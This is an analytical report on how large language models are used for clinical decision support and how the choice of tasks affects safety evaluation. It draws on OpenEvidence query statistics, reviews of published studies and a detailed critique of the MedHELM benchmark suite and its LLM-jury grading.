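# Clinical decision support with large language models: what the systems are used for and how the choice of tasks affects safety evaluation

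## What clinical decision support is, and what a safety evaluation measures

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or advice for decisions about a particular patient's care. Hospitals have used it for decades, mostly in simple forms. The US government's health-technology office, ONC, lists the usual ones in *Clinical Decision Support*: alerts and reminders, standard sets of orders for a given condition, guidelines, summaries of a patient's data, documentation templates and help with diagnosis. In a typical alert, described in the guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, and the program flags low potassium or magnesium in the patient's results. The program follows a rule written in advance, with one trigger and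 one message. According to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025), most current decision support works this way, and such alerts are effective but often unspecific, badly timed and short on clinical context.

A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text in reply, needs no such trigger. The doctor can ask it anything, including whether digoxin is a good idea at all, what else might explain the patient's nausea, or how to put the risks to a worried daughter. The company that built the model didn't plan for these specific questions, so there is no fixed list of tasks. In this report, a task is one kind of job that people give the system, defined by its input, its output, its user and the consequences of the answer.

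This open list of tasks makes it hard to vouch for the product. A program that finds lung cancer on a CT scan cannot find breast cancer on a mammogram or turn a conversation into a clinical note, and isn't expected to. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google staff, point out that traditional evaluation suits such narrow programs but works poorly for systems with hundreds or thousands of possible tasks.

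Regulators face the same difficulty. Under European device law, a manufacturer must first state a product's intended use, then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of that use. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical tool for general practitioners who suspect lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85. If a GP asks it to rule out a lung abscess instead, that use falls outside the one the manufacturer declared. The FDA also classifies software by what it does. It does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided a professional can review the basis of the estimate. The program remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event within 24 hours, and giving advice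 to patients rather than professionals also counts as a device function. A general chatbot can receive all three kinds of request.

### One patient, eight tasks

An invented patient, a 62-year-old man with severe kidney disease, wakes at five in the morning with pressure in the middle of his chest. He took sildenafil (Viagra) the evening before. He asks a chatbot on his phone whether he should worry, then goes to the emergency department, where he turns out to be having a type of heart attack that does not show clearly on the first electrocardiogram (ECG). In this example, he and the hospital staff use a language model at every step, for eight tasks in total. Real requests vary far more, but these eight are enough to show how much changes from one task to another.

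| Task | Input | Output | User | Worst plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: deciding how urgently he needs care, and where | A few sentences he types about the pain | Call an ambulance, see a doctor this week, or stay at home | The patient, alone | Telling him to wait and see; his heart stops at home |
| History | His answers so far and his hospital record | The next questions to ask him | Nurse or junior doctor | No question about sildenafil, so nobody treating him knows of it |
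| Differential diagnosis: the list of conditions that could explain his findings | History, examination, pulse, blood pressure | A ranked list: heart attack, clot in the lung, tear in the aorta, acid reflux | Emergency doctor | Leaving out a tear in the aorta, in which blood thinners can be fatal |
| Choice of tests | The list, and the time since the pain began | A heart tracing; a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, now and again later | Emergency doctor | No second troponin test; the first can be normal early in a heart attack |
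| Final diagnosis | The tracing and both troponin results | One named condition | Emergency doctor or cardiologist | "Reflux", and he goes home |
| Treatment | The diagnosis, his medicines, his other illnesses | Drugs and procedures | Cardiologist | Nitroglycerin on top of sildenafil; his blood pressure collapses |
| Dose check | Drug, body weight, kidney function | An amount and an interval | Pharmacist or nurse | Approving the usual twice-daily enoxaparin, a blood thinner that failing kidneys clear slowly; he bleeds |
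| Follow-up | The record of his stay | Medicines, appointments, warning signs | The doctor who signs the plan and the patient who reads it | No warning against stopping the drugs that keep his new stent open |

Under-triage, the error in the first row, means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. Clinicians use "management" to mean everything done about a problem, including tests, treatment, doses and follow-up. Several entries in the last column (under-triage, the missed contraindication, the wrong dose and the omitted safeguard) belong to types of error that Farrow, Li and colleagues collected from the literature on medical language models and then revised with a panel of clinicians in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026).

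A model could do well at final diagnosis and badly at triage because it has less information at triage. By the time of the final diagnosis, the hospital has run tests, and two rising troponin results nearly settle the diagnosis. At triage, the model may have only what a frightened patient typed. Users also differ in whether they can catch an error. A pharmacist may recognise a wrong dose of enoxaparin on sight, but a patient at home has nobody to check the advice.

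An error in one task can also cause harm in a later one. If a patient takes sildenafil but nobody asks about it during the history, the model may later recommend nitroglycerin, which is reasonable given the record but dangerous in combination with sildenafil. An evaluation that tests treatment advice only on cases with complete medication lists would miss this error.

### Errors, harm and the person who reads the advice

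An error of omission is a failure to recommend something the patient needs, such as the second troponin test. An error of commission is a recommendation that would harm the patient, such as giving the nitroglycerin. Counting only errors of commission would make a model that says very little look safe.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) offers one way to grade both kinds. For each case, it lists many actions a physician could plausibly take, and specialists rate each one from 1 to 9 by how far its expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less is a commission. A 9 left out or a 1 recommended is a severe error, an 8 or a 2 is moderate, and a 7 or a 3 is mild. Scores of 4 to 6 carry no penalty. In the paper's simplified example, a woman with an uncomplicated urinary infection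 should get a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. An unnecessary scan, an opioid for the pain or a trip to the emergency department would each count against the model, so excessive caution is an error too. On the same scale, our patient's second troponin test would presumably score near 9 and his nitroglycerin near 1.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues judge safety by how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. They keep safety separate from accuracy because a factually correct answer can be dangerous, for instance if it gives exact details that help someone harm themselves. A single figure for overall harm must also account for how often users bring each task to the system, and a later section includes that calculation.

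Whether bad advice reaches the patient depends on the person reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. The pharmacist who would have worked out the enoxaparin dose herself sees the model's approval and moves on to the next order. The FDA expects this bias to grow when a decision is urgent, as most were during our patient's morning, because the user has no time to consider other information. The FDA also uses "omission" for a user's failure to act because no prompt appeared, and "commission" for a user's following wrong advice. In the sections that follow, both words refer to errors in the advice itself.

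Omissions in the advice are probably harder for users to catch than wrong recommendations. A cardiologist can see a wrong drug on the screen and object to it, but may not notice a missing test because, as Wu and colleagues remark, a trusted answer with something left out looks just like a complete one.

### How researchers test these systems

Any scored test needs a reference standard, the answer evaluators treat as correct. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that these standards vary widely in rigour, from a diagnosis code in a patient's chart to the consensus of an expert panel. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms.

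The simplest benchmarks consist of exam questions. MedQA, which is widely used, contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. It would present our patient in a short paragraph giving his age, pain, kidney disease and sildenafil use, then ask which drug to avoid and list a few options. Such questions are easy to run and can be scored unambiguously. But the paragraph already contains the relevant history and leaves out everything irrelevant. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a precise information background, and contrasts it with the rich but noisy background of a real record and the incomplete background of a first encounter, where the doctor has to ask questions. It adds that a model can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing when there are four options. A high score may also reflect memory if the questions were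 in the model's training text, a problem called contamination.

A vignette is a patient case written for testing, and it is usually tidier than a real record. Exam questions contain vignettes, but researchers also use them on their own and ask for a free-text answer. In some set-ups that Xiao and colleagues describe, a second program plays the patient and reveals facts only when the model asks for them. This is much closer to the history-taking step, and a model that never asks about sildenafil will fail the test.

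Real hospital records include many irrelevant details. In MIMIC, a large collection of such records with the patients' identities removed, perhaps only a few lines of the laboratory values, diagnoses and medication lists bear on the question. Evaluations that use these records also need to account for when each entry was made. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model that has to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the record already shows that the patient got antibiotics, the model has a strong hint that no doctor had at the moment of decision.

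Free-text answers have to be graded, usually with a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by experts. For our patient, the criteria might include "orders a repeat troponin test" and "asks about recent use of sildenafil". Physicians can apply the rubric, though this is slow and fairly expensive, or a second language model can apply it to thousands of answers. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing a second model from a different family, since models can give higher scores to output from related models, and having people re-grade a sample. Neither precaution helps when the rubric omits an error that the experts didn't foresee. Farrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers to the same question, one safe and the other with a dose a hundred times too high. The same grader, using the same rubric, gives them indistinguishable scores.

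All of these methods test the model's answer, whereas a randomized study tests what people do with it. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the model and compare the results, which therefore reflect automation bias, ignored advice and misread advice. Choosing which outcome to compare is difficult. The quality of a written plan is easy to attribute to the model but only indirectly related to the patient's health. Deaths matter far more but are harder to attribute to the model because many other things influence them.

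Live monitoring begins after release. The developer watches for changes in the system's behaviour, and the hospital watches for errors in its own work. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think waiting for complaints and serious incidents will probably not be enough, because real questions often differ sharply from those in test sets and keep changing as users get used to the product. Monitoring can pick up tasks that no evaluator thought of, but only after patients have been exposed to them.

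### Construct validity

The choice among these methods depends on whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, which psychologists call construct validity. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A construct is a trait that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or depression, and a test of it is valid if differences in scores come mainly from differences in the trait. Diagnostic reasoning is a construct in this sense, and clinical safety arguably is too.

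Two older concepts, criterion validity and content validity, make this idea usable. Criterion validity is the extent to which a score predicts something outside the test. For MedQA, Alaa and colleagues suggest matching its vignettes with the charts of similar real patients and checking whether a model's accuracy on the vignettes correlates with its accuracy on the charts. Content validity is the extent to which the items represent the whole subject. A depression questionnaire that focused on sleep and appetite and hardly mentioned low mood might still predict who gets a diagnosis, but it would be a poor measure of depression.

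The choice of tasks affects an evaluation's content validity. Suppose an evaluation covers a thousand final diagnoses and finds no severe error. This is evidence of safety for only one row of the table, final diagnosis. A hospital that also takes it as evidence about dose checks is assuming that whatever makes a model reliable at diagnosis also makes it reliable at checking doses. This may be true, but the thousand diagnoses cannot show it. Users also keep bringing new tasks to a general model, so its task coverage (the share of the tasks people use it for that an evaluation has tested) will in practice be incomplete. The rest of this report examines how far, if at all, safety results apply to tasks that were not tested.

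## What clinicians ask OpenEvidence, and what published studies test

To work out an evaluation's task coverage, one needs to know which tasks people bring to a system and which tasks researchers have tested. The tested tasks are fairly easy to list because researchers publish their tests. The tasks people bring are recorded in the logs of private companies, which rarely release them. On 15 October 2026, JAMA published the first large count of these tasks from one such company.

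### 271 million questions

OpenEvidence is a clinical retrieval tool, a product that searches medical literature or guidelines and uses a language model to write an answer from what it finds. A doctor types a question in ordinary words and gets a summary with links to the sources. For *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (2026), Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Physicians were 58.4% of the users and asked 63.5% of the questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and other health workers asked the rest.

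*950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the number of active users grew from 355 in the first month to 703,265 in the last, June 2026, while the average user went from 18.0 questions a month to 39.5. These figures imply about 28 million questions in June 2026.

In American medicine, early-career doctors and some specialties use OpenEvidence more than others do. Patel and colleagues compared each group's use with its share of the workforce, so a ratio of 1 means average use. The ratio was 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows, who are still in specialist training. It was 2.00 for oncology and haematology and 1.88 for internal medicine, but only about 0.24 for radiology, orthopaedics and ophthalmology. Oncologists and internists prescribe a great deal and radiologists hardly at all, so this mix of users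 may itself increase the number of questions about treatment.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that a language model sorted the questions by clinical purpose and topic. The published percentages are based on 38.8 million classified questions from physicians, a little under a quarter of all the questions physicians asked. Of the classified questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, including the 33.1% about treatment and management and the 13.9% about diagnosis. Another 14.1% asked for drug information.

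Treatment, diagnosis and drug information add up to 61.1% of questions, more than the 51.9% for clinical decisions, so drug information must be a separate category. If each question got a single label, 4.9% concerned decisions other than treatment or diagnosis, and 34% concerned neither a decision nor a drug. Much of that 34% is probably general medical knowledge, judging by what clinicians ask elsewhere.

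These categories overlap. A question about the dose of a blood thinner in kidney failure could count as treatment or as drug information, and "what should I do next?" about a first seizure could count as management or as diagnosis. An automated classifier will have assigned many such questions more or less arbitrarily. Still, it would have to be quite inaccurate to be wrong that treatment questions outnumber diagnostic ones, because about three in ten of the questions it labelled as treatment would have to be diagnostic for the two categories to be equal in size.

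### Questions outside the asker's specialty

Patel and colleagues also compared the topic of each question with the specialty of the physician who asked it. Oncologists asked about other fields in 35% of their questions, and emergency physicians in 88%. Jena, the corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that one of the study's two main lessons was how often physicians use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

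The figure for emergency medicine needs careful interpretation, because a classifier would label an emergency doctor's question about a heart attack as cardiology, even though heart attacks are routine work in an emergency department. The 35% for oncologists is easier to interpret, because a cancer specialist who asks about a patient's diabetes is probably asking about a less familiar subject.

This matters for safety because consultation helps clinicians most on questions outside their specialty, where they are also least able to recognise an error (Nonalgorithmic, *When the answer will be there*, 2026). OpenEvidence gives its sources, so a doctor can look them up. But Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn in a JAMA editorial, summarised in Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026), that an answer can misinterpret the source it cites, or cite one that does not apply to the patient.

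It also complicates how researchers grade answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had specialists judge answers in their own field. This is a sensible way to find out whether an answer is good, but it doesn't show whether the person who asked would have noticed a bad one. A cardiologist's verdict on a cardiology answer is weak evidence of what a family doctor would have done with it.

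### How far the usage figures generalise

Patel and colleagues counted questions but did not check the answers, and they had no data on patient outcomes. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot adds that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the platform. The company has an interest in figures that show rapid adoption. It is less clear what it would gain from a high share of treatment questions, so the conflict of interest probably matters more for the growth figures than for the breakdown by task.

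A larger problem is that the log covers only one product. People ask a literature search tool questions that literature can answer, and they will ask a different product different questions. Two smaller counts give some idea of how much this matters.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put a question to two general-purpose models and chose the better reply. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes. About a third of the questions asked for medical facts or evidence, such as whether trapped air on a lung scan will clear if the patient lies face down. Roughly another third concerned treatment and guidelines, a category that includes drug doses, and about a fifth concerned cases and diagnosis. Treatment questions again outnumbered diagnosis questions, though by less than on OpenEvidence, where treatment and drug information together outnumber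 diagnosis by more than three to one.

Treatment has almost no lead in the other count, which comes from *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of another clinical assistant. Users kept diaries and ticked every purpose that applied. Across 90 entries, they ticked treatment advice 47 times, "disease details and differential diagnosis" 46 times, and diagnosis and medication details 36 times each. They also ticked individual study 31 times, and most of those ticks came from students and residents, so some questions that look clinical are not about an actual patient. The sample is far smaller than OpenEvidence's 38.8 million questions, but it is a reason not to assume that the OpenEvidence shares hold for medicine in general.

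### Uses that a question log misses

Doctors use language models for much besides asking questions. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* reached 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about their own practice, 72% said they had adopted at least one use of AI. The most common use, reported by 39%, up from 13% in 2024, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which is roughly what OpenEvidence does.

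The next uses on the list are different kinds of work. Thirty per cent of the physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Twenty-eight per cent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28% used it to summarise patients' charts. Nineteen per cent used it to draft replies to patients' messages, 18% for translation and 17% for help with diagnosis.

These are shares of physicians, so they don't measure use shares (a task's fraction of all real requests). If a doctor has AI write up twenty visits a day and consults it about a diagnosis once a month, the survey counts each task once. Documentation would very likely be further ahead if the survey counted requests.

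Some of this paperwork is effectively clinical decision support. For the man with chest pain, a chart summary that leaves out the sildenafil is as dangerous as a history that never asked about it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers 80,465 tasks that staff gave to a record-search platform called Scout. Of these, 92.5% were for direct patient care, and the most common request in that group was to summarise or synthesise the record (43.3%). An evaluation that tested such a tool on questions like those in the OpenEvidence log would miss its most common use.

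### What researchers have tested

The standard review of published evaluations, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, JAMA, 2025), covered 519 studies published between 1 January 2022 and 19 February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions, vignettes and questions experts made up.

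Of the 519 studies, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, often with licensing exam questions, and 19.5% tested diagnosis. Patient education was the task in 17.7%, and treatment recommendations in about 9%. Clinical note-taking was tested in 0.8%, and one study (0.2%) tested prescription writing.

The search for these studies ended a few weeks after the OpenEvidence data begin, when the platform had a few hundred users, and the models tested are several generations behind current ones. For *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues searched for studies from January 2023 to February 2026 in which one language model grades another's output. They found 134, of which 7 dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

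Clinical decision support was the largest group, with 54 studies. Nineteen of these dealt with diagnosis and screening (where Li and colleagues include triage), 18 with mental and behavioural health, eight with treatment, and five with clinical safety and quality. Li and colleagues call the last two groups underrepresented, and think researchers pay more attention to the early stages of care than to what happens once treatment starts.

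The table sets the OpenEvidence questions beside both reviews. The last column gives percentages of all 134 studies.

| Task | Physicians' questions to OpenEvidence, 2024–26 | 519 studies, 2022–24 | 134 model-graded studies, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and management | 33.1% | about 9% | 6% |
| Drug information | 14.1% | 0.2% (writing prescriptions) | no such category |
| Diagnosis | 13.9% | 19.5% | 14% (with triage and screening) |
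| Medical knowledge, including exams | no separate figure | 44.5% | 18% |
| Documentation | no separate figure | 0.8% (note-taking) | 16% |

The rows match only roughly. The first column counts questions, while the other two count studies, each of which may contain ten test items or ten thousand. Different people also defined the categories for different purposes. *Medical knowledge* describes a format as much as a task, because an exam question can ask which drug to give. Some of the 44.5% of studies in this category therefore test knowledge about treatment, though only in multiple-choice form, and the gap in subject matter is smaller than it looks in the first row. The newer review classifies some studies of counselling chatbots under mental health, although counselling is a treatment. Moving all 18 mental health studies into the treatment row would raise it from 6% to 19%, still well below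 a third.

Other reviews cannot be compared with the OpenEvidence shares. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, which covers studies with human graders, classifies 28.1% of tasks as clinical decision support and 24.8% as medical education and examination. The clinical decision support figure does not separate diagnosis from treatment.

The last two columns may partly reflect a decline in exam studies and a rise in documentation studies, but they also reflect how the sample was chosen. Li and colleagues counted only studies that needed a model as a grader, and multiple-choice exams can be marked without one. Exam studies would therefore be scarcer in their sample even if researchers were running as many as ever.

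Convenience probably explains much of the pattern. A licensing exam comes with an answer key, and a published case report usually ends with a diagnosis, but treatment often allows several reasonable plans, which specialists must be paid to rate. Feng and colleagues add that real questions are hard to collect at scale and that the companies holding them seldom release them, so benchmark designers have had to guess what doctors ask. Their set of 620 questions from OpenEvidence is an exception. When a language model grouped those questions by theme, "Therapeutics and Toxicity" came first and "Diagnosis and Prognosis" third. However, the sample ran across specialties and does not reproduce the platform's overall traffic.

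Few studies have evaluated OpenEvidence itself. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found 11, all limited in scope or confined to niche clinical areas. The company keeps updating the product, so doctors may no longer be using the versions these studies evaluated.

### Whether frequency is the right guide

A sceptic could accept all these figures but deny that they reveal a problem, because evaluators should test the most dangerous tasks, and those may be rare. For example, physicians presumably seldom ask OpenEvidence how urgently somebody needs care, since they are usually looking at the patient, but a wrong answer can kill. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) had good reason to test triage in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, after an earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies.

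Use shares alone cannot determine which tasks to prioritise, because a log does not show how likely or how severe the errors are. Even a task that made up only 0.1% of the platform's questions in June 2026 would have come up about 28,000 times that month.

A task's share of studies also doesn't need to match its share of questions. Each task needs enough test cases of the right kind to reveal the errors that matter, and how many are enough depends mostly on how rare those errors are. A few large, careful studies of treatment advice could improve safety more than fifty small ones. The low percentages in the treatment row are therefore weaker evidence of a gap than the low number of studies, which is eight in the newer review.

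But the danger of errors justifies only some of researchers' choices about what to test. It supports extra attention to diagnosis, since a missed tear in the aorta makes every later decision wrong, and diagnosis's share of 19.5% of studies against 13.9% of questions seems reasonable. It does not support devoting 44.5% of studies to medical knowledge, because an exam question involves no patient, and the share of such questions reflects neither how often doctors need the answers nor what happens if the answers are wrong. The shortage of tests on treatment and drugs looks worse when danger is considered, because these tasks are both common and dangerous. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports a dangerously high dose among the medication errors its researchers found in OpenEvidence's answers.

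The categories in these counts are too broad to identify the tasks that are rare and dangerous. "Treatment and management" covers choosing a moisturiser for dry skin as well as choosing a blood thinner for a man with failing kidneys. An evaluator could draw a thousand questions at random from that category, get good answers to all of them, and have tested only a handful in which a mistake would have put someone in hospital.

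## MedHELM: a list of 121 medical tasks and the tests assigned to them

An evaluator who wants to find the dangerous tasks within a category as broad as "treatment and management" needs a more detailed list. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) divides medical work into five categories, 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, and assigns 37 benchmarks to the subcategories. MedHELM extends HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a general testing project that Stanford University started in 2022, and most of MedHELM's developers also work at Stanford.

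### How the makers drew up the list

The first draft of the list came from the JAMA review of 519 studies described in the previous section, which Bedi also led. The team worked with a clinician to reorganise the review's tasks into 98 tasks and 21 subcategories. The draft therefore covered only tasks on which researchers had already tested language models, and any others could be added only if somebody thought of them later. The review had found little testing of treatment advice and almost none of prescribing.

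Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties then filled in a survey of about half an hour. They assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of the assignments matched the team's own. They also rated the draft's coverage of routine medical work at 4.21 on average, on a scale from 1 (very few tasks) to 5 (all of them). Their 107 comments led the team to add 23 tasks and one subcategory.

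The 96.7% figure shows that the labels are clear, although it isn't hard to guess that "planning treatments" belongs under clinical decision support. The 4.21 rating is better evidence about coverage, but it applies to the draft of 98 tasks. The question was also about routine work, so a rare and dangerous task could be missing without lowering the rating much.

Clinical decision support has four subcategories and 30 tasks:

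| Subcategory | Tasks | Examples | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting diagnostic decisions | 10 | Generate a differential diagnosis; interpret an ECG; suggest follow-up questions | MedCalc-Bench, CLEAR |
| Planning treatments | 6 | Check for drug interactions; screen for contraindications; predict the response to treatment | MTSamples, Medec |
| Predicting patient risks and outcomes | 10 | Predict deterioration or readmission; triage patients by predicted risk | EHRSHOT |
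| Providing clinical knowledge support | 4 | Apply guidelines; answer medical knowledge questions; track compliance with protocols | MedQA, MedMCQA, HeadQA, Medbullets, MedAlign, ADHD-Behavior, ADHD-MedEffects |

### Thirty-seven benchmarks for 121 tasks

Of the 37 benchmarks, 19 already existed, five are new uses of existing medical data, and 13 are new. Fourteen are private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Every subcategory has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have only one.

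The benchmarks therefore cover every subcategory but not every task. If each tested a different task, the 37 benchmarks would cover 31% of the 121 tasks. Some cover more than one. EHRSHOT, for example, includes questions about readmission, future diagnoses and future laboratory results. Others overlap, since MedQA, MedMCQA, HeadQA and Medbullets all consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The exact share is a matter of judgement because MedHELM assigns benchmarks to subcategories rather than individual tasks, but it is clearly well below 100%.

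The benchmarks are also unevenly spread. Knowledge support has seven benchmarks for four tasks, while risk prediction has one benchmark for ten tasks. The exam sets make up a third of the decision-support benchmarks, and at least one of them, MedQA, is now too easy to measure much. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that an OpenEvidence model answered every MedQA question correctly, and Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* lists MedHELM's version of the test as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models.

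In MedCalc-Bench, one of the two diagnostic benchmarks, the model calculates a number from a patient's note, such as the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. In CLEAR, the other, it decides from a note whether the patient has a history of a given condition, such as suicidal behaviour. Doctors need both skills, but neither involves naming a disease, and a model could have both and still leave a tear in the aorta off its differential diagnosis. Among the decision-support benchmarks, the exam sets come closest to testing whether a model would think of such a diagnosis, but they supply the possible answers.

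### The two tests of treatment planning

MTSamples contains 427 transcribed medical notes. The model reads a note and is told to "return a reasonable treatment plan for the patient". Three language models, which Bedi, Cui and colleagues call a jury, then grade the plan against a reference answer. In the paper's example, the note records a one-year-old girl's check-up, and the reference answer is a single order for a blood lead test. This is apparently what her doctor wrote down, and she may have needed more.

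MTSamples does test treatment planning, because the model has to decide what to do without a list of options, but its scoring can rate a dangerous plan as highly as a safe one. Each of three jurors rates the plan from 1 to 5 for accuracy, for completeness and for clarity, and the final score is the average of the nine ratings. Suppose a plan for the man with chest pain is complete and clear but adds nitroglycerin to his sildenafil, a combination that might kill him. Even if all three jurors notice the error and give the plan 1 for accuracy, with 5 for completeness and 5 for clarity it averages (1 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 3.67. A safe but less complete plan, with 4 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 4 for clarity, also averages 3.67.

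In Medec, the model reads a medical narrative that has numbered sentences and at most one error. It must confirm that the text is correct or give the number of the faulty sentence and rewrite it. The score depends only on whether the model correctly says whether the text has an error, so if there is one, a model that picks the wrong sentence and rewrites it dangerously still gets full credit.

This is proofreading, which is closer to the pharmacist's dose check than to the cardiologist's choice of treatment. It is useful for safety, as the makers point out, but somebody else has already made the plan, and the error can be a medical error of any kind. The models also did poorly at it, scoring between 0.52 and 0.69. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the narratives contained errors.

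One of the two benchmarks tests treatment planning, without a separate penalty for harm, and the other tests error detection. Drug interactions and contraindications are both on the list of tasks, but neither benchmark tests them separately. Some exam questions concern treatment, such as one in HeadQA that describes a boy with parasite eggs in his stool and offers four drugs. However, recognising the right drug among four is easier than thinking of it without options.

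A third benchmark, MTSamples Procedures, has almost the same instruction as MTSamples, but MedHELM classifies it as note generation. The model gets information about an operation and must return a treatment plan, but the reference answer is the surgeon's account of the operation, starting with the patient's consent and anaesthetic. A model that followed the instruction and wrote a sensible plan for the patient's recovery would presumably lose marks because its answer wouldn't match the reference.

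### How far the jury agrees with clinicians

The jury grades 13 of the 37 benchmarks, and each of those 13 requires free-text answers. Its members, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are also among the nine models that Bedi, Cui and colleagues tested. To check the jury, 20 clinicians graded 56 answers from two benchmarks, one on turning a consultation into a note and one on answering patients' questions.

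MedHELM measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. MedHELM concludes that the jury is about as reliable as a human grader, which is fair given these figures.

Matching the clinicians' agreement with each other is a low standard, because at 0.43 they often disagreed about which answers were good. BERTScore, a much simpler program that measures how similar an answer is to the reference, reached 0.44. The jury's figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 56 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.63 on patients' questions but only 0.31 on notes, where clinicians agreed with each other at 0.46.

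Neither of the two benchmarks belongs to clinical decision support, so the check does not show whether the jury can grade the treatment plans in MTSamples. The calculation also first rescaled each rater's marks to remove differences in how generously they marked. It therefore measures whether the jury and the clinicians prefer the same answers, and a jury that marked every answer a point too high would score just as well.

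### Scores, wins and ranks

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The scores still show how much results vary between tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Benchmarks | Average scores of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 30 | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | 19 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | 28 | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
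| Medical research assistance | 25 | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 19 | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Models score higher on writing notes than on administrative tasks. Bedi, Cui and colleagues suggest that free-text tasks suit language models and that administrative data may have been scarce in their training. But part of the gap probably comes from the different ways the two categories are scored. The jury grades all six note benchmarks and none of the administrative ones, where an answer must match the reference. The jury's marks were generous, especially for clarity, where the averages ranged from 4.7 to 5.0 out of 5.

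"Administration" is also a misleading name for some of the tasks in that category. In three of its five benchmarks, the model decides whether a patient should go to a hospice, a particular clinic or an ear, nose and throat specialist. These decisions concern an individual patient's care, so this report counts them as clinical decision support. A hospital that looked only at MedHELM's decision-support score would miss these tasks, which are in the lowest-scoring category.

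Averages hide even larger differences within a category. In EHRSHOT, the model reads a patient's past record and predicts whether some event will happen. The scores did not follow the overall ranking. DeepSeek R1, which tied for first overall, scored 0.22, and GPT-4o mini, which came seventh of nine, scored 0.91. A score as low as 0.22 on yes-or-no questions suggests that DeepSeek R1 predicted far too many events. GPT-4o mini may have answered "no" most of the time, which works well if the events are rare, so its 0.91 is not proof of skill.

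That ranking uses the win rate, which is the share of its 296 comparisons that a model wins. MedHELM compares each model with the other eight on every benchmark, and a model wins a comparison if its score is at least as high as the other model's. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini came first with 0.66, followed by two Claude models with 0.63, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 0.23.

A win rate can combine benchmarks with different scales, but it ignores the size of each win. The nine models' average scores were much closer together than their win rates, ranging from 0.68 to 0.77. A win rate is also purely relative. If all nine models gave dangerous advice about blood thinners, the least dangerous would still win every comparison. A model's win rate can also rise because a weaker model is added to the list.

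MedHELM also compares its ranking with general ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile on LM Arena, a general leaderboard of 224 models, but at the 44th on MedHELM. GPT-4o dropped from the 80th to the 56th. MedHELM presents this as proof that general tests cannot reliably predict performance on medical tasks.

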